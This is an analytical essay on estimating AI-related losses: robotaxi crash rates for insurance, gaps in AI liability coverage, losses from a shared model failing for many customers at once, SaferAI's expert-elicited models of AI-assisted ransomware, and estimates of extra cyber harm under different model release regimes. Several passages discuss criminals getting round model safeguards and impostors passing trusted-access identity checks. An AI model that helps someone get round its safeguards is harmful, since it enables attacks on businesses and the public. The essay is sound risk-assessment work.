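Z, the weight given to a group's own rate, rises with the amount of experience. Jang gives Austin a weight of 0.115 because its cars had driven few miles. Austin's own rate was 10.15 crashes per million miles and the overall rate was 5.59, so the weighted estimate for Austin is 6.1. Phoenix, with the most miles, gets a weight of 0.455.

Austin's rate is probably too high because it is based on too few miles. Jang did not have monthly mileage for each city, so the total was split according to each city's share of all miles through 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million miles. Waymo's later figures imply that its Austin cars drove about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

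For cities without a record, Jang's model estimates the crash rate from cities with similar streets. Its forecast for Miami is 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.045 to 11.3. The low forecast is suspicious, since none of the four cities had a rate below 2.9. It appears to leave out the effect of the software version used for most of the miles, which in the same model multiplies the crash rate by about six. The width of the range is more informative, because an insurer with that much uncertainty would need a large margin on top of the pure premium.

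People's driving changes slowly, but a software update can change how every car in the fleet drives overnight, so last year's claims may reflect software that is no longer in use. If an update introduced a fault, it would affect all the cars at once. The claims would then not be independent, and the ranges in the table above would be too narrow.

### Other AI losses have no such record

An insurer that wants to price AI liability in general needs the same three figures: the number of events, the amount of use that produced them and the cost of each event. At present it has only an incomplete count of events and scattered examples of their cost.

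In September 2026 the research organization RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read insurers' filings with state regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes their findings. Some insurers exclude AI losses, including Berkley, which filed an exclusion that applies even to a company's public statements about its AI. A second group, including Munich Re and several specialist startups, sells explicit coverage. The largest group neither includes nor excludes AI, so a customer may reasonably expect an ordinary policy to pay. RAND inferred the size of this group by elimination.

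When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may owe money for AI losses that it did not include in its pure premium. If exclusions leave a loss uncovered by any policy, no claim is paid, so the loss won't appear in claims data even if it is common.

Romanosky and Robinson also examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. Misinformation and deepfakes make up 84% of the incidents, while 60% of the lawsuits concern intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that only use AI rarely appear in the data.

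Such companies may still have large losses. Like the incidents Huwyler classified, these counts can't be used to calculate an annualized rate of occurrence (ARO), and a company that settles privately may appear in neither database. Laux and colleagues say that confidentiality agreements keep most of the recent accidents with factory robots secret.

Allianz Commercial found another reason for the gap in its own claims, where many AI losses are recorded as cyber claims, product liability, or claims against directors and officers. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026), Hinton reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it is not among the top 20 causes in the insurer's claims data. The head of Allianz's AI claims center calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg."

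If an insurer reclassifies a $5 million cyber claim as an AI claim, its expected loss from AI rises and its expected loss from cyberattacks falls by the same amount, so its total expected loss does not change. If it added a charge for AI without lowering its charge for cyber, it would count the claim twice.

Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types, and AI adds more of the loss in some than in others. When an AI system makes a harmful mistake, most of the loss may be additional, although a person could have made the same mistake. When AI is central to a legal or governance dispute, such as a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about a company's AI, much of the loss might not have occurred without AI. When AI increases the scale of fraud or cyberattacks, only the increase belongs in the additional ALE. The FBI attributes $893 million in losses to AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025,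 but that figure is the total loss rather than the increase due to AI.

The fourth type is a loss that heavy reliance on AI makes worse. One large retailer's AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work ran on a platform that failed in a cyber-related outage. AI did not cause the outage, but the distribution centers had to switch to paper, and Allianz judged that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage itself.

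Allianz also cites MIT researchers, who recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. AI use grew too, so the number of incidents per system may have risen or fallen. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of 33 a year, and Allianz says one lawsuit over exaggerated AI claims could cost insurers about $100 million. Multiplying the two gives $3.3 billion a year, but the $100 million is what a single case could cost, not the average.

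CyberCube's report organizes the possibilities more finely. Laux and colleagues define six families of events and give examples of each:

| Event family | Example | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal exposure from an AI's design or data | Authors' lawsuit over books used to train Anthropic's Claude | $1.5 billion |
| Bad information that a person acts on | Invented citations in a Deloitte report for Australia's government | Part of A$440,000 |
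| Bad decision by the AI | Air Canada's chatbot offered a refund that did not exist | Not given |
| Physical harm | Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian | $8–12 million |
| Criminal use or manipulation of AI | Deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup | $25.6 million |
| Failure of a shared AI supplier | Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for several weeks | Not given |

An average from such a short list is unreliable. The copyright settlement accounts for about 98% of the reported costs in these cases, so the single loss expectancy (SLE) depends almost entirely on whether the list includes it.

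The report also has a grid of the six families against eleven kinds of insurance policy, and CyberCube left all 66 squares for insurers to fill in. That is sensible because policy wording varies, but insurers still have to supply every frequency and average loss. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL similarly named four AI losses, from deepfake fraud to an outage at an AI provider, that trigger different policies. AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for which loss, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

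### Many customers and one model

An insurer cannot work out how much capital to hold from each customer's expected loss alone, even if its estimates are perfect. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because its AI model fails. The pure premium is $10,000 per company, or $10 million in total.

If the companies use unrelated models that fail independently, about ten have a loss in a typical year. If all of them use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Assume that the insurer must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200, which is the standard in European regulation, and that capital costs 8% a year:

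| | Independent failures | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss to survive | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital beyond the pure premiums | $9 million | $990 million |
| Cost of capital per customer | $720 | $79,200 |

With a shared model, each customer would have to pay almost $90,000 a year, before expenses, to insure an expected loss of $10,000, and few would do so. The expected loss is the same as with separate models because each company still has a 1% chance of loss. In practice, the choice of model could change that chance, since a widely used model may get more testing but also attract more attackers.

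A rule that requires insurers to hold enough capital for the worst year in 200 can leave out a rarer shared failure. Suppose the shared failure happens only once in 1,000 years and independent failures make up the rest of each company's 1% annual risk. The expected loss is still about $10 million, but the rule requires the insurer to be able to survive a loss of only about $18 million, because the shared failure is too rare to affect the 1-in-200-year figure. An insurer that met the standard would still go bankrupt if the shared model failed.

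Real portfolios lie between these extremes, and insurers have trouble finding out where. Laux and colleagues say that thousands of organizations now depend on a handful of models. An insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that it uses Claude, but can't easily learn what it uses Claude for. A company that drafts emails with a model would lose little in an outage that stopped another company's payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers go out of date quickly.

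Losses can also occur together without any technical failure. RAND identifies one way this can happen, which Hinton's account calls a legal shock, when a court ruling or enforcement action suddenly makes a common practice unlawful. Companies that use different models could then all face claims in the same year, so spreading a portfolio across AI suppliers would not protect an insurer.

### Losses larger than the insurance market

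In the prospectus for its 2026 stock offering, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed that its insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no maximum. If the same failure led many parties to claim on those promises, Anthropic would face all their claims together.

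The warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a statement that a loss could exceed insurance capacity doesn't include an estimate of its frequency or size. The unpaid part of the settlement is stronger evidence that coverage can run out, because that loss has already happened.

A coverage limit can also make the pure premium much lower than the ALE. Suppose an AI developer has $500 million of insurance, and a $50 billion catastrophe is expected once in 1,000 years. The catastrophe adds $500,000 a year to the pure premium but $50 million to the ALE. The other 99% of the expected loss falls on the developer until its money runs out, and then on the people harmed or taxpayers.

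## AI-assisted ransomware: building an estimate from its parts

Insurers have few claims from which to estimate how much crime AI makes possible. Many victims keep quiet, and criminals don't publish their failed attempts. In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI estimated the losses by splitting each kind of attack into parts small enough for experts to judge. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models built this way. The model published in most detail covers ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company's files until it pays.

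### The six steps

The procedure comes from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

| Step | What SaferAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations |
| 2. Build the model | Split the yearly loss into attackers, attacks per attacker, chance of success and loss per success |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Estimated each part for attackers with no useful AI |
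| 4. Choose capability indicators | Picked two benchmarks of hacking skill |
| 5. Estimate AI's effect | Asked experts how each part would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Ran a Monte Carlo simulation |

The lists of attackers, targets and attacks allow 560 combinations. SaferAI chose nine, favoring attacks that were already common and that AI could plausibly assist, so none of the nine involves an entirely new kind of attack.

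AI can draw in new criminals and speed up existing ones. Estimating the number of attackers separately from the number of attacks each one makes distinguishes these two effects. SaferAI also breaks down the chance of success by stage of the attack. It includes a stage only if failing there would stop the attack and no other stage already accounts for the same difficulty. Counting a 50% obstacle twice would halve the estimated chance of success, and therefore the ALE.

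Steps four and five are needed because a benchmark score doesn't measure losses. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

### The $102 million baseline

The published sum covers one narrow scenario. A criminal group of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. It steals their data as well as locking their files, and it always gets in by the same general route. Without useful AI, the expected loss is:

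10 groups × 200 attacks each a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Multiplying the first three numbers gives an ARO of 128 successful attacks a year. The $0.8 million is the SLE, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for expected ransom (an average payment of $550,000 multiplied by a 30% chance that the victim pays). The result is a financial ALE for all victims worldwide combined. If there were 500,000 companies of this kind, the ALE from this scenario would be about $205 per company.

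Murray and colleagues call each group an "actor". A reader who mistook ten actors for ten people would conclude that each criminal causes $10 million of damage a year, but the model implies about $1 million.

The researchers reached ten groups by starting with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 40% of the groups attack companies of the right size. Of those, they assumed that 40% both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the groups that do both break in the way the scenario describes. Because they relied on so many assumptions, their estimate ranges from one group to 40. The 0.064 comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine stages, each between 50% and 90%.

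### Checking the sum against ransom income

At these values each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member. Murray and colleagues estimate that each member keeps perhaps $150,000 after the ransomware's makers take about a fifth and the group pays its other costs. That is five times the $30,000 they assume a Russian security professional earns, so the crime would be worth committing. It is low compared with the $1.9 million that one affiliate of the LockBit ransomware operation extorted over three years.

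As a second check, they scale up the ransoms collected by all ten groups, about $20 million a year. The groups have 100 members out of an estimated 3,000 people working as affiliates. If all affiliates collected the same amount per person, total ransoms would be about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

The checks support the ransom figures, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the SLE. Neither check tests the recovery cost, which comes from a survey by the security company Sophos. Respondents reported on their most significant attack, so the figure is probably too high for a typical one. The checks also don't show whether the individual inputs are right, because half as many attacks with twice the chance of success would produce the same income.

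The number of successes per group is less certain. When the researchers count groups, an affiliate can be one person or a whole group. But to estimate attacks per group, they treat records of roughly three to six successes per affiliate as successes per person and multiply by ten. If the records already count a group as one affiliate, the multiplication is a mistake. This estimate was only one of three behind the 200 attacks a year, and the researchers relied more on how many attacks ten people could carry out. Still, their calculation implies about 13 successes per group, and using three to six instead would cut the ALE by more than half. The true figure may be in between, since a group of ten should manage more than an affiliate working alone.

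Another problem is that the sum multiplies the most likely value of each input, while an ALE requires averages. The number of groups is most likely ten but could be as high as 40, which pulls the average up. SaferAI's formula for the average of such an estimate is:

average = (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6

With a low of 1 and a high of 40, the average is 13.5 groups. Applying the same formula to every input, using the published low and high estimates, raises the ALE to about $162 million.

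SaferAI also had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline. To test one reviewer, the researchers changed three of twelve probabilities and rewrote the reasons for them. The reviewer had been warned that some values might be false, and objected to all three. The researchers had changed the probability for one stage from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The test shows that a reviewer can catch large errors, but it doesn't show that the original values were right.

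| Change to the calculation | ALE |
| --- | --- |
| None (as published) | $102 million |
| Three to six successes a year per group | $24–48 million |
| The reviewer's 60% for one stage | $123 million |
| Averages instead of most likely values | $162 million |
| Recovery cost of $1.5 million, from Sophos's 2024 survey | $213 million |

The sum also excludes any losses from the 1,872 attacks a year that fail. If each cost its target $10,000 to investigate and clean up, the ALE would rise by about $19 million.

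### Two benchmarks and nine experts

To estimate AI's effect, SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programs, which pay people to find such flaws. In late 2025, the best scores the researchers used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

SaferAI wanted benchmarks that AI was far from mastering, so that future improvement would raise the scores. AI models have since solved nearly all of Cybench. Five of the ten inputs that SaferAI asked experts about depend on Cybench, including the recovery cost and the size of the ransom. Those five are now near the top of their scale, so even a much more capable model would hardly change them. The link to ransom size was weak from the start, and Murray and colleagues say that neither benchmark is likely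 to correlate strongly with it.

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to help with the ransomware model, and nine agreed. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of AI capability. Each level was defined by a benchmark task, and the experts estimated what the input would be if that task were the hardest the criminals' AI could reliably solve. For each estimate, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and stated how confident they were that the true value lay within the range.

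The experts then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Afterwards, the experts estimated everything again and did not have to agree.

The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the loss per attack, and they disagreed more about these when the benchmark task was harder. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty. Only some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between an estimate's distance from that average and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38.

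In each draw of the final simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every input from that expert's ranges. Someone who expects many attackers may also expect large losses, and taking all the inputs from one person preserves that link. Mixing different people's answers in one draw would let high and low answers partly cancel, making the result look more certain than it is.

### Simulated experts

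One model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. SaferAI therefore used human experts only for the ransomware model and estimated AI's effect in the other eight with simulated experts. These were five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each told to answer as a different kind of specialist, such as a malware analyst. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) defend this approach in *Scalable Delphi*, arguing that language models may have absorbed enough technical writing to give useful probabilities at a cost low enough for wide use. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's models.

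SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the nine people. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

These gaps multiply. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the loss per attack were each 70% lower than the human experts', their estimate of yearly loss would be 97% lower, even if both groups agreed on every probability. In the actual results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times the simulated one.

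The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model played all five roles and so their opinions were not independent. For some inputs, they estimated a smaller effect from AI that could solve a harder task than from AI that could solve only easier ones. This is inconsistent, because they had been told that AI able to solve the harder task could also solve all the easier ones.

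No records show which group was closer to the truth. The humans may have overestimated what AI does for criminals. But the comparison gives some reason to think the loss estimates in the other eight models may be too low, and little reason to trust their narrower ranges.

### Results from the nine models

The nine scenarios range from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable state agencies. In seven of them, access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected yearly loss. Amateur email fraud had the largest proportional increase. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

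The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Murray and colleagues found a second cause: the baselines often had long upper ranges, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline is 1 to 40 groups, most likely 10, and a simulated expert answers 8 to 14, most likely 11. The most likely value rises, but the average falls from 13.5 to 11. Part of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may therefore come from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

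For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' answers gave the following yearly losses. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a lognormal distribution:

| AI available to criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | Approximate average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion | $450 million |
| Solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion | $780 million |

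The additional ALE from AI is the difference between two averages. Subtracting the $102 million baseline from the $103 million gives $1 million a year, but doesn't measure that difference, because the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution and the $102 million is a product of most likely values. The averages here are several times higher than the peaks.

Given the experts' ranges, there is a 5% chance that the average yearly loss is higher than $1.7 billion. This does not mean that one year in twenty will have losses that high. The table shows uncertainty about the ALE, so it can't replace a loss exceedance curve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that the method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks for this reason, and recommends modeling extreme losses separately.

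The estimates also assume that defenders don't improve their security in response to AI and that criminals get around every safeguard on the AI they use. Both assumptions probably make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI. This factor should apply only to the additional ALE, because criminals who can't use the AI can still attack without it.

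The models measure losses only in money. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people, and two of their scenarios are attacks on electricity networks. If a power cut closed a hospital, the results would include only the economic loss, so these scenarios also need a human ALE.

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommends using the models to compare options, such as which defenses to strengthen first. Not relying on the exact dollar figures is sensible, because they change a lot when the inputs change slightly. But comparisons between scenarios also need caution, because the way simulated experts set their ranges helped turn an increase into a decrease.

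### Many narrow questions or one direct question

SaferAI could have described an AI system to the experts and asked how much damage criminals would do with it in a year. Other researchers have asked direct questions like this. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had certain capabilities.

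Narrow questions are easier to answer from evidence. A security specialist may know how often companies detect intruders, but few people have a good sense of the worldwide yearly cost of one type of ransomware. Separate estimates also show where experts disagree. Two experts whose totals differ tenfold may agree about an attack's chance of success and disagree only about the number of attackers. A company choosing between safeguards needs these separate estimates because each safeguard affects a different part of the attack.

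But small errors in many narrow answers can compound. If experts overestimate each of the nine stages by 10%, the ALE comes out 2.4 times too high. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the ALE is typically off by only about 30%. Shared errors are therefore the greater danger, and experts who read the same news and answer the same questions will probably share some.

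A more serious objection is that experts estimate only the quantities in the model, so the total misses whatever the model leaves out. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. Victims will then spend more on defense, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. An expert asked directly for the total loss can take all this into account, but SaferAI's method treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent and holds defenses fixed. Experts may agree on every individual estimate and still reject the total because they don't accept the model that combines the estimates.

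Asking experts directly for the total has the opposite weakness, because two experts may give the same figure while imagining different attackers and victims, and nobody would notice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges a similar problem with narrow questions, since experts can picture different ways of completing the same stage. The product of their answers may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

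Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that splitting a question into parts improves experts' estimates, but none of them dealt with AI-assisted crime. SaferAI did not ask the nine experts in its study for a direct estimate, so the study can't show which method is more accurate. A fair test would be to ask the same people both kinds of question about something measurable, such as next year's total ransom payments, and compare the answers with the outcome. Until someone does this, there is a stronger case for using estimates of the parts to choose safeguards. A direct estimate of the total is a useful check, and a large gap between the two totals would suggest that the model is missing something.

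### When the rate changes within a year

Even a good estimate can go out of date quickly. SaferAI built its baselines largely from two or three years of earlier records, and ransomware costs can change a great deal in that time. In Sophos's surveys, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year.

The number of attacks could change even faster. Suppose a country's privacy regulator receives 200 breach reports a month in the spring and 1,600 in October. If AI was a factor in only some of the October breaches, the increase can't all be counted in the additional ALE. The number of separate attacks may also have risen less than the number of reports, since one breach at a shared supplier can lead many companies to report.

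An analyst who calculated an ARO in May would have expected 2,400 reports a year. If the October pace continued for a full year, there would be about 19,000 reports and, at an average loss of $100,000 each, a yearly loss of $1.9 billion. If the pace lasted one month and then fell back to 200 a month, there would be 3,800 reports and a loss of $380 million. One month of data isn't enough to tell which is more likely.

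A company can still work out how such a change would affect its decisions. If the break-in rate rose eightfold for the company with the customer database, the monitoring service that was not worth $15,000 a year would save it $80,000 a year.

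## Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks

SaferAI's method estimates the loss from one kind of attack at a time. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the total loss from all the kinds of attack the model could assist, and how that total depends on who can use the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates both.

They wanted a way to compare capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected from it. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cyberattacks. In April 2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same hacking test but crossed no formal threshold.

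Anterola and colleagues express all of this as additional expected harm per year, which is a financial additional ALE. For each kind of attack, they calculate this with and without AI:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

They add up the differences and multiply the sum by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access without safety filters.

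### The $500 billion baseline

The baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). Earlier estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* reviews 27 of them, then builds a new estimate from surveys of victims and figures for security spending. The new estimate is about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion lost by businesses and other institutions, and $100 billion spent on prevention. The 90% range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

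The business figure starts from a UK government survey. In one year, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered real harm, and the worst incident cost each of them £8,260 on average. Averaged across all businesses, that is about $726 each. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this to allow for other incidents, then scale it up to the British economy and the world. The tripling is a guess. Counting only the worst incident would give about $60 billion worldwide, and treating all of the roughly 20 yearly attacks as equally bad would give about $1.2 trillion.

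The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey in which Americans lost an average of $49 a year to six kinds of online crime. In their list of inputs, the researchers put those six kinds at 14% of all cybercrime against individuals, but their calculation uses an older figure of 30%. With 14%, individuals would lose about $440 billion and the total would be about $740 billion, which is still inside the 90% range.

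Anterola and colleagues use the $500 billion as the harm from successful attacks, although a fifth of it is spending on prevention. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure as correct only to an order of magnitude.

### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

They divide the baseline among ten kinds of attack in five tiers of attacker. For password theft by low-skill criminals, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

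16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The same steps for all ten kinds of attack give:

| Tier | Baseline | Extra attempts | Share of these that succeed | Additional harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-skill attacks in bulk | $120 billion | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud, ransomware against smaller companies | $140 billion | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
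| Attacks on well-defended organizations and suppliers | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on infrastructure and whole countries | $30 billion | 2% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The two lowest tiers, which rely on volume more than skill, account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total.

Only the 60% comes from a test of the model. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated network as small and weakly defended, so 60% is probably too high for large companies. With only ten runs, the true completion rate could also be anywhere from 26% to 88% (a 95% range), which would put the total between about $58 billion and $76 billion.

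The estimated total for a model that never completed the simulation would still be $49.9 billion, because the assumptions for the other tiers don't depend on the test. The $67.9 billion estimate for Mythos Preview is relative to having no AI at all. If criminals already have weaker models that account for the $49.9 billion, public access to Mythos Preview adds $18 billion, which is the more useful figure for deciding whether to release it.

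The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If all attackers in the three lowest tiers succeeded at the higher rates, the additional harm would be about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues note that the estimate could also be too low because a model that works without supervision could add far more attacks than the fixed percentage increase used in the calculation.

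### The release multipliers

The multiplier for each way of releasing a model has several parts:

multiplier = access × capability kept × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can get the model, and leakage covers routes such as theft. For "trusted access", where the company checks who its customers are, the multiplier is 0.001 for the lowest tier. It rises to 0.09 for the highest because a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business. For open weights, where anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, the multiplier is 2 for every tier.

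| Release | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

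Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public access allows. That percentage falls from 7.4% with a baseline of $100 billion to 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion.

The researchers assumed the multipliers rather than measuring them. Trusted access appears to pass at every baseline in the table, but that depends heavily on the multiplier of 0.009 for criminals who attack large companies. If it were 0.05, trusted access would add about $1.05 billion at the central baseline and fail. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, using evidence such as how often a company's identity checks let impostors through. They also say that decisions about release should take the calculation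 into account but not rest on it alone.

### Testing the estimate

Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the figures are not independent evidence for that total. The two ransomware entries imply 125,000 successful attacks a year and $155 billion of harm. Chainalysis traced $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. If ransoms are about a fifth of the loss, as in SaferAI's model, that implies total ransomware losses of about $4 billion. Even if Chainalysis missed most payments, $155 billion is hard to believe. If ransomware costs much less, other crimes must cost more for the total to stay at $500 billion, and the additional harm could rise or fall depending on which crimes they are.

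The ten kinds of attack overlap, like the retailer's threats, so adding up their losses can count one loss twice. For example, criminals sometimes use stolen passwords to start a ransomware attack.

There is a second estimate of the 60% success rate in the paper itself. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, most of them borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold gap unexplained and use the higher figure. The table shows what happens to the estimate for public access when the weakest inputs change:

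| Change | Additional harm a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 8.4% success against large companies | $52.4 billion |
| Defenders cancel all additional harm in the two lowest tiers | $18.3 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion, and defenders cancel the harm in the two lowest tiers | $3.7 billion |
| All three changes | $0.55 billion |

Anterola and colleagues base their case on the conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year whatever the baseline. This holds under any one or two of these changes, but not all three. No one knows how likely all three are together, because they use single values throughout and leave a Monte Carlo simulation for later work.

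The proposed threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, would require a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed The Last Ones at a reliably non-zero rate with a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because a model that fails every run may succeed if allowed to work longer.

### Gross and net harm

Except where an offset is stated, these totals are gross harm. They count the additional harm from attackers using AI but assume that defenders gain nothing from it. Defenders also use AI to find flaws before criminals do and to detect break-ins. Anterola and colleagues estimated how much this could reduce the total by subtracting part of the additional harm in the two lowest tiers, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. Subtracting a quarter of that harm lowers the total to $55.5 billion, half to $43.1 billion, and three quarters to $30.7 billion.

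In this test, defensive AI can cancel some of the new harm but can't reduce the $500 billion in losses that criminals would cause anyway. If better defenses cut that baseline by 14%, they would save more than the $67.9 billion and the additional ALE would be negative. Lukosiute and colleagues consider a net benefit possible but say that nobody has the data to confirm it. They also expect the benefits to go mainly to large companies and rich countries, which spend the most on security. AI could then reduce total losses worldwide while small businesses and hospitals lost more.

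A developer can also help defenders without giving everyone full access. OpenAI limited the September 2026 release of its GPT-6 Astra model to defensive uses and planned to open its more advanced functions to defenders in stages, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). The paper's multipliers can't show the advantage of such a plan, because they apply only to harm. Estimating net harm would require a second set of multipliers for how much of the defensive benefit each kind of release preserves.

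### A yearly total and a limit for one incident

The $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total for about 2.4 million additional successful attacks. These attacks cost about $29,000 each on average, so a year with that total could include no incident close to $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a reference point.

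Applying the law's limit requires the yearly chance of at least one incident above $1 billion. In the paper's figures, only the two kinds of attack in the highest tier cost more than $1 billion on average. AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds a year, or one in about 380 years. But attacks on software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and AI adds 0.35 successful ones a year. If one in five of those cost more than $1 billion, AI would add one such loss about every 14 years. The paper doesn't give enough information to calculate the yearly chance, because it reports only an average loss for each kind of attack and not a loss exceedance curve.

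*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 study from the research organization GovAI, estimates that self-spreading malicious programs could plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year if AI gave many more attackers the skill to build them. As a separate measure, it collects expert estimates of the probability that at least one such attack causes $10 billion or more in damage.

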